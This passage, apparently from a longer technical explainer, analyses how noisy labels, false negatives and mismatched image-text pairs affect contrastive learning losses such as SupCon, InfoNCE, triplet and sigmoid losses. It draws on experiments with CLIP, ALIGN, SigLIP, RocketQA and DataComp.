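The paper also adds a term that makes the loss a valid lower bound on the mutual information between image and class, which SupCon's loss is not guaranteed to be. Adding only this term gives a loss called ProjNCE, which improved on SupCon only slightly on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent noise, from 86.4 to 87.1 per cent. The median helped more on STL-10. At a noise probability of 0.4 it scored 60.8 per cent, against 58.9 for SimCLR and 51.6 for SupCon, and it stayed ahead of SimCLR until somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. The median therefore extends the range of noise in which using labels helps, but only up to a limit.

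### Wrong labels and wrong pairs

The same nominal noise rate can do mild or severe damage, and much of the difference comes from how many pairs it corrupts. The usual asymmetric noise scheme for CIFAR-10 changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so a rate of 40 per cent corrupts 20 per cent of all labels. Some groups stay pure, since trucks can be relabelled "automobile" but no other class is relabelled "truck". The third column below comes from counting the pairs in each group, and the accuracies come from the SymNCE benchmark.

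| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Labels wrong | Same-label pairs that are right | SupCon's loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, 20% | 10% | 84% | 3.0 |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 20% | 73% | 5.8 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 20% | 64% | 6.0 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 40% | 38% | 12.6 |
| Symmetric, 60% | 60% | 20% | 31.3 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 80% | 11% | 37.5 |

Across all rows, the drop in accuracy grows as the share of correct pairs falls. It roughly doubles when the share goes from 64 to 38 per cent, then more than doubles again when only one pair in five is correct.

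This helps to explain the seemingly reassuring results on Cora. *Fast and Featureless Node Representation Learning with Partial Pairwise Supervision* learned embeddings of Cora's papers from the links between them, which the experimenters left intact, and from pairs marked "same class" or "different class", with some of the marks flipped. Instead of InfoNCE, it used a loss that penalises the squared distance between papers of the same class and pushes papers of different classes in opposite directions. Guessing scores 50 per cent on the clean test pairs. For comparison, the experimenters included DeepWalk, which builds its embeddings from the links alone, so only the classifier on top uses the flipped marks.

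| Network, method and number of pairs | Clean (%) | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, pair-trained, 100,000 | 82.1 | 80.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Cora, pair-trained, 500,000 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| Cora, DeepWalk, 100,000 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Cora, DeepWalk, 500,000 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 78.4 |

Flipping 20 per cent of the pairs lowered the pair-trained embeddings' scores by only 1 to 2 points, but this is mild noise. If Cora's seven classes were equally common, about 11 per cent wrong labels would make 20 per cent of the positive pairs wrong. With 40 per cent flipped, the scores fell by 9 to 12 points, and DeepWalk's fell less in each comparison. As with SimCLR and SupCon, the embeddings trained without the corrupted supervision degraded less.

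The graph experiment is also milder because it flips each pair separately. Cora has 2,708 papers, so with 500,000 pairs each paper appears in about 370 of them. At 20 per cent noise roughly four in five of those are right, so the correct marks can outweigh the wrong ones. A wrong class label makes nearly all of an image's positive pairs wrong at once. With ten classes and 40 per cent symmetric noise, 60 per cent of the positives for a mislabelled image belong to the class named by its wrong label, and 4 per cent to its true class. Drawing more pairs from the same images repeats the same errors, and over many epochs the network can memorise them.

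Even with independent errors, extra pairs help only if each item appears in enough of them. On a second network of 169,343 papers, raising the number of pairs from 50,000 to 500,000 did not reduce the effect of noise. With 40 per cent of the pairs flipped, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the smaller set and by 2.5 on the larger. Each paper appeared in only about six of the 500,000 pairs, too few for the correct pairs to reliably outweigh the flipped ones. The model also learned little from the pairs even without noise. With 50,000 clean pairs it scored 58.6 per cent, the same as the paper reports for embeddings trained on the links alone.

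## Hard negatives and false negatives

Wrong labels and bad crops put unrelated items among the positives, but training data can also contain false negatives, which are related items treated as negatives. According to the fourth premise, embeddings become sharper and more robust when training concentrates on hard negatives, the ones closest to the anchor. Ordinary contrastive training includes no check that negatives are unrelated to the anchor, and the closest ones are the most likely to be false negatives.

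### How InfoNCE divides its push

Differentiating the InfoNCE loss with respect to the similarity $s_i^-$ of one negative gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i^-} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i^-/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

The second fraction is the softmax probability of that negative. The probabilities of all candidates add up to 1, so the total push on the negatives equals the pull on the positive. Dividing by the total push gives each negative's share of it:

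$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i^-/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

The positive does not affect how the push is divided among the negatives, and a negative that is 0.1 more similar to the anchor than another gets $e^{0.1/\tau}$ times the other's share. This is why, in the first worked example, the closest of three negatives went from 40 to 67 per cent of the push when the temperature fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

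Real batches are larger and contain items of the anchor's own class. Suppose the anchor is a dog and the batch has 250 negatives from ten equally common classes. The 25 other dogs have similarity 0.5 to the anchor, the 25 cats have similarity 0.3, and the remaining 200 pictures have similarity 0. The table shows each group's share of the push.

| Temperature | 25 dogs (false negatives) | 25 cats (true hard negatives) | 200 others |
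|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 14.5% | 63.8% |
| 0.2 | 49.4% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 11.4% | 4.5% |

In an example with invented similarities, the anchor is a dog. Other dogs, which are false negatives, make up a tenth of the negatives but account for more than four fifths of the repulsion at a temperature of 0.1. The encoder has most to learn from the cats, whose share of the repulsion peaks near 0.2 and shrinks at lower temperatures as the dogs' share grows. The pattern follows from the purpose of training, because a useful encoder places dogs near dogs. As the encoder improves, more of the closest negatives are false.

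### Two corrections

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) addressed false negatives in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, two years before Chuang's work on RINCE. They first found that, on CIFAR-10, an encoder whose negatives all came from other classes beat one trained in the usual way. Choosing such negatives requires labels, so they looked for a way to estimate the same loss without labels.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that a randomly drawn item belongs to the anchor's class. The average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over all items then mixes the average over the anchor's class, with weight $\pi$, and the average over the other classes, with weight $1-\pi$. Solving for the second average gives

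$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{other classes}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right]}{1-\pi}$$

The debiased loss multiplies this estimate by the number of negatives and puts the result into the InfoNCE denominator. In the example at a temperature of 0.5, the average over the batch is 1.25 and the average over the dogs is 2.72. The formula gives (1.25 − 0.1 × 2.72) / 0.9, or 1.09, which is the true average over the 225 pictures that are not dogs.

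Without labels, though, the average over the dogs is unknown, so Chuang and colleagues estimate it from other views of the anchor. A second view of the same dog resembles the anchor more than another dog does, so the formula subtracts too much. If the second view's similarity to the anchor is 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.72, a third too low. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula subtracts 810 from 17.7, and the result is negative. The loss therefore keeps the estimate at or above $e^{-1/\tau}$, and once the estimate reaches that floor, the loss stops pushing this anchor's negatives away.

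The correction also needs a value for $\pi$, which users have to estimate or tune, and the theory assumes that classes are about equally common. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) objects to using the same $\pi$ for every item. The caption "a dog" may fit dozens of pictures in a batch, while the name of a particular bridge may fit only one.

Robinson and colleagues kept this correction and added a preference for hard negatives. They draw a negative with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s/\tau}$ times its frequency in the data, where $\beta$ sets the hardness and $\beta = 0$ recovers the debiased loss. They can do this by reweighting the negatives already in a batch, without changing how they assemble batches. If those weights are held fixed, the push on a negative is proportional to $e^{(1+\beta)s/\tau}$, so $\beta = 1$ at a temperature of 0.5 distributes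 the push among negatives as plain InfoNCE would at 0.25.

Their theory contains the best link between hard negatives and robustness to wrong labels. As $\beta$ grows, the loss approaches its worst case over all negatives from other classes. An encoder that minimises this worst case maps each class to its own point and spaces the points as far apart as possible. Xue and colleagues needed compact groups like these to prove that a linear classifier can learn the correct classes even when some training labels are wrong. The worst-case result, however, assumes that positives always share the anchor's class and negatives never do.

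An experiment by Robinson and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. When the positives were ordinary augmented views, raising $\beta$ too far lowered accuracy. When they instead used labels to choose the positives, and therefore to estimate the correction, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. Hard negatives therefore help as long as the method can separate them from false negatives.

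At their best settings, hard negatives raised SimCLR's accuracy by 7.3 points on STL-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the gain was slight and disappeared with many negatives. The debiased loss had raised accuracy by 4.26 points on STL-10. None of these experiments corrupted the data, so they measure only the harm from naturally occurring false negatives.

Both papers also compared their losses with a weak baseline, SimCLR at a temperature of 0.5. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned the temperature for all three methods and found the best value to be 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on STL-10.

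| Method | CIFAR-10, τ = 0.5 (%) | CIFAR-10, tuned (%) | STL-10, τ = 0.5 (%) | STL-10, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.10 | 92.19 | 81.05 | 87.91 |
| Debiased loss | 92.00 | 92.09 | 84.26 | 88.20 |
| Hard-negative sampling | 92.12 | 92.10 | 87.44 | 87.46 |

After tuning, the three methods are within 0.8 points of one another on both datasets. Lowering the temperature gives most of the gain that the special losses showed on STL-10. The formula for the push roughly predicts this for hard-negative sampling.

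### InfoNCE as training for the worst case

Wu and colleagues took this result as a sign that InfoNCE already tolerates false negatives, and they offered a theory of why. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case over a set of data distributions instead of for the one distribution that produced the data. An identity connects it to InfoNCE. If $Q_0$ is the distribution from which training draws its negatives, then

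$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Q_0}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right] = \max_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[s] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0)\right\}$$

The left side is the part of InfoNCE that deals with negatives, multiplied by the temperature, with the positive left out of the denominator as in Wu and colleagues. On the right, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. An imaginary opponent reweights the negatives to maximize their average similarity minus a penalty of $\tau$ for each unit of divergence. A low temperature makes the penalty smaller, so the opponent can use a larger set of distributions. The opponent's best choice gives each negative its softmax weight $w_i$.

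The guarantee follows from the size of that set. If the set contains the ideal distribution, meaning the one without false negatives, the worst case is at least as bad as the ideal case, so a low InfoNCE loss implies a low loss on ideal negatives, apart from sampling error. Reaching the ideal distribution means removing a share $\pi$ of the negatives and scaling up the rest, so the set must allow a departure of $-\log(1-\pi)$. This is 0.105 for ten equally common classes and 0.010 for a hundred. In the example with the dogs, any temperature up to about 0.44 allows that much.

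This defence against false negatives is weaker than it sounds. The ideal distribution gives the other dogs no weight, but the opponent gives them 24 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 0.44 and 84 per cent at 0.1. Training therefore prepares the encoder for a shift towards false negatives rather than away from them. The bound doesn't need an opponent either. The average similarity to the anchor is 0.03 over the ideal negatives and 0.08 over the whole batch, so the plain average is already an upper bound on the ideal one. This holds whenever false negatives are closer to the anchor than true ones. The opponent's worst case at a temperature of 0.1 is 0.45, a much looser upper bound.

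The theory gives better protection against a shortage of hard negatives. If a batch contains few cats, the set still includes distributions with more of them, so the encoder has to learn to separate cats from dogs.

The sampling error in the theorem is also large. It is about 5 at a temperature of 0.5, with similarities between −1 and 1, 510 negatives, a thousand candidate models and 95 per cent confidence, while the loss that the theorem bounds cannot exceed 2. The error shrinks with more negatives but grows rapidly as the temperature falls.

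The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Wu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 labels to remove a chosen share of the false negatives, then searched for the best temperature. The more false negatives they left in, the lower the best temperature was. They explain this by the need for a larger set. From the softmax weights alone, we would expect the opposite, since a low temperature concentrates the repulsion on the false negatives. Neither explanation settles the matter. For any share of false negatives, accuracy fell once the temperature moved far enough from its best value.

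Wu and colleagues do not extend the claim to outliers, and they name sensitivity to outliers as a weakness of InfoNCE. If one stray picture with similarity 0.9 is added to the batch of 250, it receives 2 per cent of the push at a temperature of 0.5 and 65 per cent at 0.1. Their remedy, ADNCE, multiplies the weights by a bell-shaped curve so that the push is strongest at a chosen similarity instead of at the highest one. On STL-10 it scored 88.00 per cent after 400 epochs, about the same as the tuned losses in the table above. The theory also does not cover errors in the positives, so it does not guarantee robustness to mismatched pairs.

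### Triplet losses and mismatched pairs

Lowering the temperature all the way to zero turns InfoNCE into an older loss. Multiplied by $\tau$, it approaches $\max(0,\ \max_i s_i^- - s^+)$, which depends on a single negative. Adding a margin $m$ gives the triplet loss with the hardest negative, long a common choice for matching images with captions:

$$\max\left(0,\ m + \max_i s_i^- - s^+\right)$$

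Mismatched pairs can dominate the gradient of a hinge loss that uses only the hardest negative. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the hardest negative has similarity 0.5. A correct pair at 0.8 has zero loss and no gradient, while a mismatched pair at 0.1 has a loss of 0.6 and a full-strength gradient. If a fifth of the pairs are wrong and the correct ones have all cleared the margin, the wrong pairs supply the whole gradient. The effect is weaker with InfoNCE. In the earlier example with one negative and scores of 2 and −2, the same share of wrong pairs supplies 65 per cent of the gradient.

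Using the hardest negative makes the effect of a wrong caption worse. For an image with the wrong caption, the hardest negative is the other caption in the batch that fits the image best. If the right caption is in the batch, it is likely to be that negative, so the loss both pulls the wrong caption closer to the image and pushes the right one away.

Researchers in metric learning, the field that developed the triplet loss, noticed that some negatives are too hard even with reliable labels. Robinson and colleagues recount that these researchers turned to "semi-hard" negatives, which are less similar to the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin. For the mismatched pair with similarity 0.1, that rule would skip the right caption at 0.5, but the loss would still pull the anchor toward the wrong caption.

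### Where most of the learning comes from

In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) tested how much each kind of negative contributes. Their loss, used in the model SigLIP, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether each image and text belong together, so individual pairs can be removed without affecting the loss on the others. A batch of about 16,000 images and texts has 268 million negative pairs. Zhai and colleagues masked negatives until, at the extreme, only 1.6 remained for each positive instead of 16,000.

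Keeping only the hardest negatives almost preserved the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping a random selection lowered it, and keeping the easiest did "not work at all". Keeping the hardest and training for longer, so that the model saw as many pairs in total as it would have with all the negatives, improved accuracy slightly.

This is good evidence that an encoder learns most from its hard negatives. It is less direct evidence about robustness, because the experiment added no noise; Zhai and colleagues corrupted the training pairs in a separate test. Still, the web data already contained errors, and training on the closest negatives would have gone badly if most of them had been true matches. Apparently, few other captions in a random batch of 16,000 web images fit an image as well as its own.

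False negatives become more common when the search for hard negatives goes beyond the batch. Suppose a collection of 8.8 million passages contains ten that answer a question but lack a label. About one in 200 random batches of 4,096 passages would include one of them. A search through the whole collection for the passages closest to the question is designed to find all ten.

### Unlabelled answers in text search

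In text search, a dense retriever embeds questions and passages in one space and returns the passages nearest to a question. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained one on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages and an average of 1.1 labelled answers per question. They checked by hand the unlabelled passages among the retriever's top results for 100 questions and found that about 70 per cent were correct or highly relevant.

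Other researchers confirm that the labels are incomplete. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) reports that a good ranker's top results often looked at least as good as the labelled passages. MS MARCO's annotators saw only ten passages per question, all chosen by an existing search engine. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) reports that training questions in DuReader, a Chinese dataset, have 2.57 labelled answers on average. The evaluation questions, whose annotators saw results from more and stronger retrievers, have 4.93. If the two sets of questions are alike, the training labels miss nearly half of the relevant passages.

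Qu and colleagues then measured how these missing labels affect the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten results, multiplied by 100.

| Negatives used in training | Score on MS MARCO |
|---|---|
| Answers to other questions on the same processor | 32.39 |
| Answers to other questions on all eight processors | 33.32 |
| With mined hard negatives, unfiltered | 26.03 |
| With mined hard negatives, filtered | 36.38 |

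Adding unchecked hard negatives lowered performance by 7.3 points, while adding filtered ones raised it by 3.1. The filter was a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and passage together, and it kept only passages it scored below 0.1 for relevance. In a manual check, its confident judgements of relevance and irrelevance were more than 90 per cent accurate. The cross-encoder's own training negatives were random picks from the top 1,000 results, where false negatives are presumably rarer than at the very top.

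Unfiltered mining doesn't always hurt performance. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports MS MARCO scores of 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with hard negatives from keyword search, and 0.330 with ANCE, which repeatedly mines the nearest passages with the retriever under training. However, these results come from different systems, and the basic run by Qu and colleagues reached 0.3239, close to ANCE, with no mined negatives. The survey also compares ANCE with the finished RocketQA system and credits a 12 per cent improvement to the removal of false negatives. RocketQA also had more negatives, a different language model and extra training data, so the table above is a cleaner test.

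Another option is to avoid sampling negatives from the very top of the ranking. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which samples passages ranked near the labelled answer, so that they are neither too easy nor too hard. This needs no second model, but it excludes some of the hardest true negatives along with the false ones.

### Relabelling with language models

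More recent work uses a language model to read the passages. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in seven training sets, then used the more capable GPT-4o to recheck the questions that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. The paper left one set unchanged because its task, finding counter-arguments, does not suit the method. The shares below come from the paper's counts for the other six.

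| Training set | Questions | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Still flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |

Their text gives the MS MARCO figure as 56 per cent, which does not match the counts. A flagged question has at least one false negative among its hard negatives, and each MS MARCO question has 25 hard negatives. Most flagged questions had only one false negative, so perhaps one hard negative in twenty is false. Qu and colleagues found a far higher rate, 70 per cent, at the top of the ranking.

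Thakur and colleagues compared three ways to handle false negatives: deleting the whole question, deleting only the false negatives, and relabelling them as correct answers. They scored the resulting retrievers on BEIR, a set of search benchmarks, using nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5 (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
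|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Whole question deleted | 0.506 | – |
| False negatives deleted | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| False negatives relabelled as answers | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Deleting the false negatives made almost no difference. Relabelling them helped more, so much of the gain probably comes from adding correct answers rather than removing noise. On the seven benchmarks least like the training data, relabelling raised E5's score by 2.0 points, from 0.425 to 0.445. These gains are smaller than the ten-point gap between filtered and unfiltered negatives in RocketQA, likely in part because the share of false negatives was lower and the benchmarks were different.

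The new labels have errors too. On 670 question-passage pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.32. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. One question asked which of two named magazines is about food, and GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines.

Other retrieval datasets have needed similar cleaning. *Rank1* (2025) used an early version of its model, which reorders search results, to filter the model's own training data. This removed about another 10 per cent, mostly false negatives. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites work in which language models reduced false negatives more effectively than a cut-off on similarity scores.

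*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses open-source models to sort hard negatives into three groups. A model copies out any sentences in each passage that help to answer the question, then ranks these snippets together with the one from the labelled answer. Passages whose snippets rank above the labelled answer's become positives, those whose snippets rank below it are dropped from training, and those without a snippet remain negatives. On BEIR, relabelling and dropping together beat either step alone.

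ARHN relies on the labelled answer being right, because its instructions require any snippet that contradicts that answer to rank below it. Thakur and colleagues found a question asking when the leading ice hockey league was founded. One passage labelled positive gives 1997, the year a single team was founded, while a supposed negative gives the correct year, 1917. With the 1997 passage as the reference, ARHN would rank the correct passage lower and drop it.

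## Image and text pairs from the web: scale against noise

Thakur and colleagues could use a language model to check half a million search questions. The first large image-text models trained on hundreds of millions of web captions, and their developers relied on quantity instead. The fifth premise is that errors average out with enough pairs. This works for random errors, though it takes more data and computing time. However, many errors in web captions are not random.

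### How CLIP and ALIGN chose their captions

OpenAI's CLIP learns by predicting which caption in a batch goes with which image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presented this task as an efficient and scalable way to learn image representations from raw text. The trained model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the model picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's.

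CLIP's 400 million pairs were selected from the web. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text contained one of about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. The limit kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones.

Jia and colleagues built ALIGN's training set of 1.8 billion image-text pairs by following the recipe for Conceptual Captions, a heavily cleaned set of about 3 million pairs, but leaving out most of the cleaning. They removed small images, images with more than 1,000 alt-texts, texts that many images shared, and texts that were shorter than three words, longer than twenty words, or full of rare strings. None of these rules checks whether a text describes its image. One text in the final set is "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg", which mixes a caption with parts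 of a file name.

ALIGN and CLIP scored almost the same on zero-shot ImageNet classification, with 76.4 and 76.2 per cent. ALIGN was trained on four and a half times as many pairs, which suggests that OpenAI's selection of pairs for CLIP helped. The comparison is rough because the two models also used different encoders.

### What a noisy pair is worth

Jia and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by training one architecture on different amounts of raw data and on Conceptual Captions. They tested retrieval on MSCOCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions. They also found each ImageNet test photograph's nearest neighbour among the training photographs and checked whether the two shared a class.

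| Training data | Right caption ranked first (%) | Right image ranked first (%) | ImageNet neighbour of same class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| ALIGN data, 3 million | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| ALIGN data, 6 million | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| ALIGN data, 12 million | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |
| ALIGN data, 180 million | 52.0 | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| ALIGN data, 1.8 billion | 55.4 | 41.7 | 69.3 |

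Raw pairs do much worse than an equal number of cleaned pairs, but four times as many raw pairs do better. By interpolation between the rows, one cleaned pair is equivalent to roughly two to three raw pairs. A developer who is short of pairs does better to keep everything if cleaning would discard more than about two thirds of the collection.

The last two rows show how quickly the returns diminish. Ten times as much data raised the ImageNet score by only half a point, and a smaller network gained 0.7 points or less on every measure. Both sets have the same share of bad captions, so the extra billion and a half pairs did little to offset the remaining noise.

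A second measurement holds the pictures fixed and changes only the text. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. The text names the photograph's class in 94 per cent of cases, so few captions are plainly wrong, but many are cluttered. The text for one picture of a payphone runs to well over 170 words.

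A CLIP model trained on these photographs and their Flickr text scored 31.5 per cent on ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues replaced the text with a template containing only the class name, the score rose to 50.5 per cent. An ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs scored 48.7 per cent. Some of the 19-point gap arises because the templates use the same words as the test. Even so, irrelevant words in mostly correct captions lower accuracy substantially when there are only half a million pairs.

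Removing the messier captions with a filter that kept only English text cut the set to 367,000 pairs and lowered the score to 26.5 per cent. As in the ALIGN experiment, the loss of pairs outweighed the benefit of less noise, because the set was already small.

### Random corruption: the SigLIP test

Jia and colleagues compared datasets whose noise they had not chosen. Zhai and colleagues added noise of known kinds in known amounts. They trained medium-sized image and text encoders from scratch on 3.6 billion examples, in batches of 16,384, with either the usual softmax loss or their own sigmoid loss, and corrupted the data in five ways:

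- They replaced an image with random pixels, with probability $p$.
- They replaced a text with a sequence of random tokens (the word fragments that a text encoder reads), with probability $p$.
- They shuffled the pairing of images and texts within a share $p$ of the batch.
- They corrupted images and texts together.
- They corrupted images and texts and also shuffled the pairs.

The sigmoid models stayed ahead of the softmax models as each type of corruption increased. Zhai and colleagues plotted the results without a table of accuracies, and their text describes only the ranking. The test therefore gives much weaker evidence of how well either loss handles corruption than of which one handles it better.

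For the sigmoid loss, let $s$ be the similarity of an image and a text, $t$ a learned multiplier and $b$ a learned offset, and write $u = ts + b$. The loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-u}) \ \text{for a true pair}, \qquad \log(1+e^{u}) \ \text{for any other combination}$$

The sigmoid loss is the logistic loss, which is not symmetric and, like InfoNCE, pulls hardest on the pairs that look mismatched. These properties therefore cannot explain its advantage.

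One likely reason for the sigmoid loss's robustness is that a bad pair does less damage to the other pairs in the batch. Under softmax, the push on the negatives adds up to the pull on the positive, so a positive with a low score increases the push on the negatives. Suppose a caption has a score of 5 with its own image and 2 with an image of a similar scene. Softmax pushes the similar scene away with strength 0.05. If random pixels replace the caption's own image and their score is 0, the push on the similar scene rises to 0.88, although its score is still 2. Under the sigmoid loss, the push would not change, because it depends only on the similar scene's own score. Zhai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite earlier findings that sigmoid losses tolerate label noise in ordinary classification.

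Shuffled pairs also harm both losses the way they harm the triplet loss, because each image's own caption is still in the batch as a negative.

With unlimited data, shuffling should not change which loss ranks pairs better. Under random mismatches, the ideal sigmoid score equals the ideal InfoNCE score minus a constant that depends only on the batch size. Both losses would therefore rank all pairs correctly given unlimited data, and the differences in the test come from finite training.

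The batch size used in the corruption test also favours the sigmoid loss on clean data. In a separate experiment on clean data with larger encoders, the sigmoid loss scored 72.3 per cent on ImageNet at a batch size of about 16,000, against 71.7 for softmax. At 98,000, softmax led by 73.2 to 73.0. Zhai and colleagues ran the corruption test only at the smaller size, so part of the sigmoid loss's lead in that test may have nothing to do with noise.

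### Errors that repeat

Random pixels and shuffled captions are errors without a pattern, but other errors are systematic. For example, thousands of used-car advertisements give the price instead of describing the car. A small calculation shows why the difference matters.

Take two features, "kayak" and "lake", each of which averages to zero across the dataset. As in the example with two microphones, multiply the features of each image by those of its caption and average over all pairs. With perfect captions, the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Now let 30 per cent of the captions be wrong, either because they belong to random other images (left) or because the writers put "lake" where the picture shows a kayak and the reverse (right):

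$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Random errors weaken both features equally and leave them separate. In the right-hand table, the strongest direction is "kayak and lake together", with strength 1. The direction that distinguishes them has strength 0.4 and would vanish if half the captions were swapped. More data does not help, because the values in the table are already averages over unlimited pairs, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.3.

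Tables of this kind determine what a contrastive model learns, at least in simple cases. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* proves that, for linear encoders, each step of gradient descent on a loss like CLIP's amounts to finding the strongest directions of such a table. It also shows that training on pairs of images and texts can find the useful features better than contrastive training on images or texts alone. This fits the rule that alignment cancels noise that the two members of a pair do not share.

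*Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to non-linear encoders with one hidden layer. It models an image and its caption each as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, plus random noise. In a small set of trusted pairs, the image and caption have the same features. In the much larger web set, each image feature is missing from the caption with probability $C_s < 1/2$, and with the same probability the caption contains an unrelated feature that tends to accompany that image feature. The paper replaces InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss, as the proof about wrong labels did.

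They proved that after training on the raw pairs, single neurons respond to both a true feature and the false feature that accompanies it, so the model cannot tell the two apart. This does not show up in the training loss, which comes close to its minimum on raw pairs as well as clean ones. The random noise does little harm, even though it carries far more energy than the features, because it is spread over so many dimensions that it barely overlaps with any one feature.

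Recaptioning, which means writing new captions with a model, repairs the damage in their analysis. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the two encoders on all the pairs, good and bad.
2. Fine-tune a caption generator on the trusted pairs, and have it write a new caption for every web image.
3. Compare the old and new captions with the image, using the encoders from step 1, and keep whichever is more similar.
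4. Train the encoders again on the improved pairs.

After the last step, each feature has neurons that respond to it alone, as if all the pairs had been trustworthy. Sun and colleagues also proved that the retrained model accurately classifies new kinds of images without further training, while the model trained on raw pairs does not. The proof depends on the trusted pairs, because without them the caption generator would learn the same false associations. A real caption generator also makes its own errors, which would repeat across the dataset.

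Captions that omit details also limit what a model learns. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that methods like CLIP assume aligned pairs, and analyses captions that omit or alter some aspects of an image. It proves, under mild assumptions, that the model learns exactly those aspects that the captions neither omit nor alter. Misalignment therefore acts like an augmentation. If captions often leave out the colour of a car or get it wrong, the model learns to ignore colour, just as SimCLR does when its augmentations distort it.

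Tolerating random errors does not protect a model against deliberate ones. An attacker's pairs all push the model the same way, so they can teach it a specific mistake even when they make up a tiny share of the training data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) belongs to a separate line of research on defences against such attacks.

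### Fewer and better pairs

When developers can collect more pairs than they can train on, noise does a different kind of harm, because bad pairs use up training steps that could have gone to good ones. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this situation. It supplied 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed the training code, the network and the number of examples processed, so researchers could change only the choice of pairs.

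The best filter raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool. The resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, keeps about 11 per cent of the pairs, so training goes through it about nine times instead of through the whole pool once. Gadre and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's data and with LAION, a family of public datasets whose creators had used an existing CLIP model to remove pairs with low similarity.

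| Training set | Pairs (billions) | Examples processed (billions) | Image network | ImageNet, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.4 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 75.5 |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 72.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 73.1 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | 34 | ViT-g/14 (larger) | 78.5 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 79.2 |

With the same training budget, going from 0.4 to 2.3 billion LAION pairs added 0.3 points. Using a smaller set of better-chosen pairs added 6.1 points. The larger network in the fourth row needed nine times as much computation and still scored lower than the model trained on DataComp-1B.

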